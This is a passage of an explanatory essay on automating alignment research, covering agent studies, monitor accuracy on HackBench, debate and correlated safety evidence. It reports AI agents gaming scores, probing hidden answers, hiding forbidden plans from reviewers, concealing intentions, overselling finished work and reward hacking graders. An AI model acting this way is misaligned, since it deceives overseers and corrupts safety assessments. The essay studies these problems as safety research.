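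Petri is one of several AI tools now used routinely in safety research. In the August study alone, Claude models surveyed the literature, checked code and looked for cheating, and language models graded many of the benchmark answers. Researchers can also use Petri's scores as a target for improving a model. Chen and colleagues had two groups of 12 agents each spend a week reducing all ten failures at once, one group in a model with 32 billion parameters and the other in a model with 72 billion. Both groups succeeded, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent test of their work because they had used its scores as their target.

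The agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. One refinement steered the model's internal activity away from flattery while it wrote those answers, which produced cleaner training examples. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, but this result is only suggestive because it compares one run with the survey and one without. In another test, agents had to produce methods that an AI judge considered novel. In Petri's audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

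The tests had two limits that matter for using these methods in real products. The researchers checked only a few general abilities, so a method may have damaged others. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how companies now train their models.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, however, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both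 scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

The humans and the agents worked under different conditions, and Chen and colleagues don't present the comparison as like-for-like. The humans proposed an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing its results, while the agents learned from repeated attempts. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of three percentage points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

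On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and human researchers 20%. These figures overstate the agents' advantage, because the 20% is an average over the proposals of six people, good and bad, whereas the 85% is the average result of several complete searches. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best single human proposal.

The difference in cost is harder to explain away. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model time, not counting the chips for its experiments, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

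### A weaker model training a stronger one

Any plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next depends on a weaker model improving a stronger one. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this, using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished model had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its products. It was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 156.

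Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

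That ratio is hard to interpret because Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while a finished product has to behave well in far more situations. The experiment shows that an AI agent can quickly correct specified faults in a leading model slightly stronger than itself. It provides little evidence about whether a much weaker agent could do so, or whether the agent would find faults that nobody had specified.

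Anthropic's researchers have since described the study more cautiously. Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and describes the failures as "well-characterized". The researchers also weakened their claim that the chosen methods preserve general capability to "largely preserves". The new title is more accurate, because an agent has nothing to optimise if a failure has no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of success may not carry over to work that only people can judge, because people can miss an agent's errors.

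### Cheating, and how much of it monitors catch

The agents in the April study often found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks. The agents also found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

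For the August study, the researchers made cheating harder by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions and by never showing them the test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts and identified cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the researchers reported none of them as methods.

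The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found, and monitors miss a good deal. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory published on 30 October, tested this with HackBench, a benchmark of 169 records of AI agents doing machine learning research. One of the research tasks comes from Anthropic's April study. Every record contains at least one hack, such as adding the test data to the training data. The agents produced the hacks themselves in 41 records, and the researchers had a language model insert them in the other 128. A typical record contains more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack.

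On HackBench, a monitor has to identify the exact commands that cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of them on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 65 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor in the August study, found only about 55%. The two tasks differ because Chen and colleagues only needed to know which attempts involved cheating, not which commands, and their monitor read each long record in stages. HackBench also contains no honest records, so it can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. Even so, the results suggest treating 2.4% as a minimum.

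Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The company warns that this may not hold for future models. An agent that sabotaged research and hid its intentions would be even harder to catch.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that outscored 28 researchers in the August study, did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on this model the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they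 would a submission to a leading conference.

One question was close to alignment research. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked about the personas a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other question, from a group at the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

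The graders rejected both papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six. But the agents had done well at the practical work of reviewing the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven colleagues the team had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

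The agents fell short because of poor judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' early ideas, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A separate AI reviewer, which each agent could consult, never recommended accepting a draft and pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later criticised. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

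They did produce a few minor findings that interested the graders. One concerned "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect. An experienced researcher might follow up on this finding, but it didn't answer the question the agent had received.

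Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To guard against such biases, they published the reviews and most of the raw material. They repeated the Toronto experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

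Both models are now several months old, and newer ones may do better, as GPT-6 Astra did on the open-ended physics projects of FrontierPhysics.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability because conference reviewing is erratic. When two committees at the machine learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

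### How much human direction helps

In the August study, human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. But people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks and defined the score for every run, so the agents only had to search.

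Li and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to do that earlier work itself. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to create benchmarks for AI research agents, and AI reviewers rejected tasks that were broken, impossible or pointless. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%, which makes it nearly useless for comparing strong models. When a person asked in one sentence for tasks about whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83% on the resulting benchmark. When the person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, it scored 66%.

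Advice during the work also helped. The agent had stopped making progress after five rounds on a benchmark about bugs that quietly spoil a model's training. The researchers then continued the run both with and without three concrete instructions from a person. Muse Spark itself scored 64% on the benchmark the agent made with the instructions, compared with 88% on the one it made without them.

The experiments were few and small, with ten tasks in each benchmark. The detailed specification always came with the selected sources, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The researchers also had a view to defend, since one of the senior authors, Jason Weston, had co-written a 2025 paper arguing that people and AI should improve AI together. They expect agents to need less help as models get stronger, but the results suggest that agents are currently weakest at the part of the work that Chen and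 colleagues assign to people.

Staff at the leading companies still decide what to research. OpenAI, for example, says that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A model that recognised promising proposals could take over some of this work, and Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to measure that ability in *TASTE*. Baig was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Joren and Benton work at the company. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them. From these scores they built 92 pairs in which a confident researcher considered one proposal clearly better.

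Other researchers agreed with that opinion an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The human figure depends on careful selection of the pairs. Before the researchers discussed the proposals and set aside their less confident judgements, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Some of its remaining errors came from favouring proposals that closely answered the question in its prompt, although it had been instructed not to focus on that.

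## Judging alignment research when no test gives the answer

Before discussing the proposals for TASTE, safety researchers agreed on which were better barely more often than they would have by chance. When experts can't agree on which work is good, a developer has no reliable judgments to train an AI on. Premise 3 of the case for automation is that people can tell good alignment research from bad, or can train AI that does it well. How plausible this is depends on the kind of research.

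### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In the post "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" (22 November 2024), Leike calls a task crisp if someone can check the result and experts agree on it, as with a mathematical proof or a benchmark score. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Adding reviewers helps with random mistakes. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right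 about 90% of the time, but if they all have the same blind spot, the vote is no better than one reviewer's opinion.

| Research task | How people can check it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A proof assistant checks every step | Crisp |
| Reduce a model's sycophancy score | Run the benchmark | Crisp |
| Write a clear summary of an experiment | Read it | Fuzzy, easy to judge |
| Choose which research direction deserves more money | Ask experts, who often disagree | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise |
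| Decide what an honesty test shows about behaviour in real use | Argue about it | Hard to supervise |
| Combine hundreds of studies into one estimate of risk | Argue about it | Hard to supervise |

Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will cause harm once people rely on it, and they can't find out by deploying it and waiting to see. Instead, they measure proxies, such as the model's answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal about the risk of harm, which is an imprecise judgement even when the measurements are precise.

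Crisp tasks also contain many small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation and how to describe what happened. A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* argued that such choices occur throughout the research process, so nobody can separate and check them all. Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste. For this reason, Anthropic had its automated researchers work on weak supervision, where progress would let them take on fuzzier problems.

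### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike's plan for automating alignment research has always relied on the idea that people can evaluate work more easily than they can produce it. In a December 2022 post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he called this "a very general principle" and said it applied to alignment research too.

In many familiar cases, checking work is easier than producing it. A reviewer can spend an afternoon reading a paper that took a year to write. A student can follow a proof that they could not have found. Computer science has a formal version of this idea. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. For example, checking a completed grid in a large sudoku takes far less work than filling one in.

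John Wentworth objects that these examples come from problems people already know how to check. NP contains only such problems by definition, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether a given program will.

Defenders of Leike's claim reply that a client doesn't have to accept everything a contractor delivers. If a program's behaviour is unclear, the client can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. The same policy could work for alignment research, provided that good solutions exist in a form people can check and that a clever contractor can't make a bad solution look obviously good.

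In computer security, for example, confirming that a program has no holes is very hard because the reviewer must rule out every possible attack, but confirming a particular hole is often easy because someone can demonstrate the attack. An AI that finds flaws could therefore help people a great deal, since they can check each flaw it reports, though they have to trust that it searched well when it reports none.

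Wentworth adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If reviewers faced execution for overlooking a mistake, almost nobody would feel qualified to review. The reply is that almost nobody would dare to write papers under that threat either, and that most delegated work needs only a fair chance that someone will catch a bad result. A fair chance is enough for most alignment experiments, because a later experiment can correct mistakes, but the decision to release a system that could take over is much closer to the case Wentworth describes.

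He also argues by counting that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page alignment proposals that could convince a reviewer would work, because working is a demanding requirement beyond being convincing. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would convince the reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a system that picks a convincing proposal at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works.

This calculation applies equally to human authors, yet they sometimes write correct papers. They try to work out what is true rather than choosing at random among convincing documents, and their readers usually have grounds to believe that they do. Carlsmith describes this as the difference between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent such a consistent story, but the same alibi from a superintelligence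 would be weak evidence. Counting arguments are therefore strongest against an AI trained only to win approval, and weaker if developers have independent evidence about how the AI reaches its conclusions.

Yudkowsky objects to the training itself. Training can teach an AI to produce answers that judges recognise as good, but it gives no obvious way to get answers better than the judges can recognise. He imagines that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to warn it if its forecast of AGI around 2050 was groundless. The organisation holds essay contests to find its own mistakes, but its judges keep giving the prize to essays that say AI is even less of a risk than it thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. Yudkowsky says his own institute would have the same problem.

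In response to Yudkowsky's questions about his chain of AI generations, Clymer agreed that rewarding an AI for telling people what they want to hear would fail. He expects developers to train mostly on tasks with known answers and add a little human oversight at the end. The difficulty then is whether good behaviour on those tasks carries over to alignment research.

Leike's position, which is more modest than critics sometimes suggest, is that people with AI assistance are better at judging alignment proposals than at writing them. In a discussion with Wentworth and others, Leike distinguished this from the stronger claim that people can reliably reject every bad proposal unaided. If the stronger claim were true, ordinary training on human feedback would be enough for the first automated researcher, but Leike thinks it is unlikely. Leike and the critics agree that unaided human approval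 is an unsafe guide, but disagree about how much AI assistance can improve it.

### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

Both sides have good examples because alignment research contains very different kinds of work. Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. Tasks where a number should go up, such as a benchmark score, are at one end. In what he calls normal science, which falls in the middle, researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Conceptual research is at the other end. Neither experiments nor mathematics can settle its questions in time, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing.

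His definition depends on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future do count.

Much of alignment research is empirical. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned. In another, Baker and colleagues punished a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning and found that it learned to hide them while continuing to cheat. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and test rival explanations. Unlike biologists, they can also inspect and change any number inside the model they are studying, then quickly run the experiment again.

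Leike's claim is most convincing here. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found for reducing known failures took many hours to discover, but a benchmark could score each one quickly. Carlsmith also expects companies to spend a lot on judging AI work in biology, medicine and business, where success is often fuzzy too, and thinks alignment researchers could borrow the results. He warns that these may arrive late if companies automate AI development before the other sciences.

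Conceptual alignment research includes working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, defining what it means for a system to be an agent, and designing an overall strategy. Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's objections are strongest here. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without settling them, and when experts can't settle a question, it is hard to decide which answers to reward in training. Carlsmith is somewhat hopeful because philosophers often agree on what counts as a good argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

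The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than it looks. Wentworth once wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to one another, and found estimates of about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. He concluded that the shorter figure was the time the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells, and that the researchers had wrongly assumed it left mainly by reabsorption. An experiment couldn't help until someone noticed that assumption, because repeating the measurements would just have confirmed both numbers.

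Carlsmith replied that this is still normal science by his definition, because biologists can test the explanation once anyone suggests it. Wentworth's answer raises the same problem as security holes. He can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has missed something specific, but he can't check a claim that it has missed nothing. An automated researcher trained on testable suggestions may therefore look very good while leaving out the most important ones.

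Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can rely mainly on empirical work to build an alignment MVP, his term for AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers. They could then use enormous amounts of automated empirical research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. But he accepts that even for that first system, a good safety argument would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk.

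In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests several ways to make progress without solving fuzzy tasks first. Researchers can already score work in some areas, for example by using automated audits to measure the alignment of finished models. In others, they could write a list of criteria, let agents optimise against it, and tighten it whenever the agents exploit a gap. Agents with poor taste could make up for it by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments several times. Leike also notes that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time.

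These measures would probably make empirical research much faster, but they would help less with the fuzzy part. A decision that takes an hour can determine whether the next thousand hours are useful. Repeating an experiment also doesn't reveal a faulty assumption in its design, as Wentworth's two measurements show.

### How honest research could lead to a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine how these difficulties could affect the whole plan. In their model, each generation of AI agents works with people to study the next and produce an "overall safety assessment". This is an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is high enough, developers release the system, which then helps to assess its own successor. The estimate also has to be calibrated. If developers release a hundred systems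 that each have an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't scheming, their research could pass extensive human checks and support a confident conclusion that is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next system, though in that case people would at least learn that they had failed.

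People make such mistakes without AI too. The paper argues that mistakes in automated research will be harder to find, and gives several reasons.

Training on human approval can leave an agent with only the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training penalises those 90, and in the ideal case the agent stops making them. It now makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers notice none of the remaining 10 kinds, so they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent has become reliable.

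Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name can tell it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it won't scheme elsewhere. A person would be unlikely to choose that name. Reviewers could easily fix the file name, but a model may also recognise from subtle features of the text that another AI wrote the test, and few human reviewers would check for that.

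The amount of research makes both problems worse. More papers contain more mistakes in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will catch a smaller share. People currently design most of the measures that agents optimise, such as the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Once agents design the measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

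Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence may depend on reasoning that people can't follow, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar concepts or patterns an AI has learned from huge amounts of data. Lean can't check such reasoning the way it could check an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The paper supports these claims mainly with argument, along with examples from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while saying they have finished. He sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks.

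These examples suggest that models become less reliable where checking is harder. But people caught the mistakes in every example, so the examples can't show that AI mistakes are harder to catch than human ones. AI can also find mistakes that people miss, as GPT-6 Astra did when it exposed errors in physicists' answer keys. The claim about approval has the firmest basis because it follows from how the training works, while the claim about arguments that people can't follow concerns systems nobody has built.

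### Why trial and error may come too late

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief, and most sciences recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They understood one another's papers, but that didn't prevent the mistake. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 gave strong evidence against the aether. Einstein's special theory of relativity made it unnecessary in 1905, and the eighteen-year wait did little harm.

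Researchers correct errors best where experiments are quick and decisive. In psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, large efforts to repeat published studies have failed to reproduce many of the results. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research could likewise be mostly right or mostly wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell.

In alignment research, the decisive experiment may be releasing the system. Carlsmith contrasts this with capabilities research, where a flawed idea leads to a failed training run and the company tries again. If a flawed safety assessment leads a company to release a system that can take over, there may be nobody left who can correct the mistake.

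Trial and error still works for current systems, as the measured improvement in Claude models during 2025 shows. It becomes harder to rely on when a system is strong enough that one failure can't be undone. Everything developers have learned by then comes from weaker systems, whose misbehaviour was often obvious because those systems wrote down what they intended to do. Judging how far those lessons apply to the stronger system is itself a task that is hard to supervise.

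### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Even if every study is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant acts out a character it learned in training. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may lose their value.

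Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a study looks reassuring with probability 0.9 if the system is safe, and with probability 0.3 if it is scheming. Before seeing any studies, a developer considers both equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each independent reassuring study multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.3/0.9, or one third. After ten of them,

odds of scheming = (1/3)¹⁰ = 1 to 59,049

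The chance of scheming is therefore about 1 in 59,000, and most people would call the system safe.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that in this case each study looks reassuring with probability 0.9 whether or not the system is scheming. A scheming system can then pass all ten in two ways. It can be lucky ten times while the assumption is true, or the assumption can be false:

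P(ten reassuring studies, if scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰

P(ten reassuring studies, if safe) = 0.9¹⁰

The luck term is so small that it hardly matters. Dividing the first line by the second gives odds of almost exactly 1 to 10, so the chance of scheming is about 1 in 11. A developer who treats the studies as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance if they share the doubtful assumption |
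|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 10.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 11 |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the chance of scheming. Even a thousand would leave it at 1 in 11. This weakens the case for a plan whose main advantage is that AI can produce research in huge quantities. Testing the assumption behind the studies is far more useful. If one good experiment cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1 in 101. Varying the studies helps nearly as much. Two groups of five would bring the chance of scheming down to about 1 in 94 if each group relied on a different assumption, with an independent 10% chance of being false.

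The exact result depends on how often the studies look reassuring when the assumption fails. If they always do, instead of 90% of the time, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 5. Real assessors would also have to guess the 1 in 10, and they can't assign a probability to an assumption they haven't noticed.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but they come from different schools, disagree about theories and make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents trained to score well with the same automated judge also pick up its biases. Something similar has already happened within single projects in FrontierPhysics, where agents checked a result using a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. Using models from several companies would reduce the number of shared mistakes,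 though those models learn from much of the same text.

The pattern of shared assumptions can also change without warning. If a new system learns to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed this was impossible become unreliable at the same time. Engineers who write safety arguments for other dangerous technologies sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how their pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers could use them too. These maps can only include the links people have found. An agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to combine, but they would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

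### Training on tasks that people can check

Since approval is a poor guide on tasks that are hard to supervise, developers might train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. Models often generalise this way. But good results on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, are weaker evidence of such generalisation than they seem, because people can judge writing fairly well and companies train on those judgements directly.

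Bowkis and colleagues give a more relevant example, in which the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The agent is instead trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. This may teach it what makes models lie, which could help it design better tests. Or it may learn only how models behave in those particular tests, and if the tests don't measure honesty, what it learns won't be about honesty either.

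Researchers can't use the agent's score on the real task to tell which of these has happened, because they have no reliable way to score that task. To find out, they would need either a theory that predicts how skills carry over or a better way to judge the real task.

Carlsmith proposes a partial check. Suppose people can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not of level 3. They train an AI on level 1 only and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. Automated researchers could run thousands of such experiments and look for patterns in when training transfers to harder problems. The step to level 3 is still a guess, because it alone goes from problems people can grade to problems they can't. Carlsmith adds that the method fails altogether if the AI deliberately behaves differently when people can check its work.

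### Debate and decomposition

The other remedy is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a paper's experiment shows that a model is honest, one person or AI might check whether the code ran the test the paper describes, another whether the model could have noticed the test, and another whether the questions resemble the model's real work. Someone then combines the answers. Developers can train an AI to imitate the combined judgement, use it as an assistant on harder questions, and repeat the process on still harder ones.

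In a debate, one AI defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever side wins. Suppose the defender argues that a new model is honest because it passed a long series of tests. The critic picks the step that looks weakest, perhaps the claim that the model couldn't tell it was being tested. The defender has to support that step with smaller claims, and the critic chooses one of those to attack. They continue until they disagree about something the judge can check directly, such as whether the test is mentioned in one line of a log. If each round divides a claim into ten smaller ones, six rounds narrow a million steps to one, and the judge doesn't have to read the rest.

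Debate uses the fact that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. It could help with Wentworth's worry that an AI will report no problems, because the critic gains by finding one. It works only if the critic can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it when shown it.

One gap that Bowkis and colleagues identify in these methods is that some of the small questions still lack clear answers. Experts disagree, for example, about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one, yet existing methods assume that a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Decomposition still helps if the small questions are easier than the original, but nobody has established how often they are in alignment research.

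The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so one broken step defeats it. A safety assessment consists of many uncertain pieces of evidence that partly depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, a critic could find nothing wrong with any single study, because the mistake is in treating the ten as independent. No existing method deals with this satisfactorily. Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, has no obvious reason to be unfair to it.

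In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning couldn't help. If so, the lack of progress may be due to the choice of test tasks, and it is only weak evidence against the methods.

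Researchers can test oversight methods now by using questions that the judge finds hard but someone else can answer. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. For safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team tell an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to catch them. They also propose testing how well agents forecast groups of events that depend on one another, the skill needed in the ten-study example.

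They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. The better its predictions, the less the new studies have left out. People would then have fewer results to combine. But a good score would show only that the new studies match the original research, including any mistake that runs through all of it.

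Good results in such experiments would justify more trust in automated research at about the level of today's experts. Extending that trust to more advanced research is harder. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many debates they heard. Human experts may one day face the same problem with superhuman alignment research. He considers it substantially easier to evaluate the work of the first automated researchers, which should be no more advanced than that of the best people in the field.

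## Trusting an AI system to work on the safety of its successor

Companies already use AI to help evaluate new AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, describes an alignment assessment that produced tens of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of them, and AI models helped review many more. The reliability of such an assessment depends on the models that help produce it, and premise 4 of the case for automation is that those models do the work honestly.

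### Honest error, reward hacking and scheming

Research done by an AI agent can mislead people because the agent made a mistake, was trying to get a high score, or wanted to mislead them. The results may look the same. If a safety test wrongly gives a new model a perfect mark, the agent that wrote the test may have overlooked a bug, made the test easy to get a better grade itself, or wanted the model to pass. Developers need to know the cause because the fixes differ.

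An honest error is one an agent makes while trying to do the task properly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its newest model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise. The model cited papers that had little bearing on the problem and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. It helps to get second opinions on such work, especially from people or models with different training, and to repeat experiments by another method. The agent doesn't resist these checks, but reviewers may share its blind spots.

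In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) asked the general-access version of the same model to speed up a program. The grader measured only one function, and the model reward hacked by doing an unusual amount of the work outside that function and tuning the program to the examples in the test. The remedy is to fix the scoring and add a held-out test. Such fixes matter beyond the single task because reward hacking can spread to other tasks. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in tasks the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic audited every training environment of that type and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

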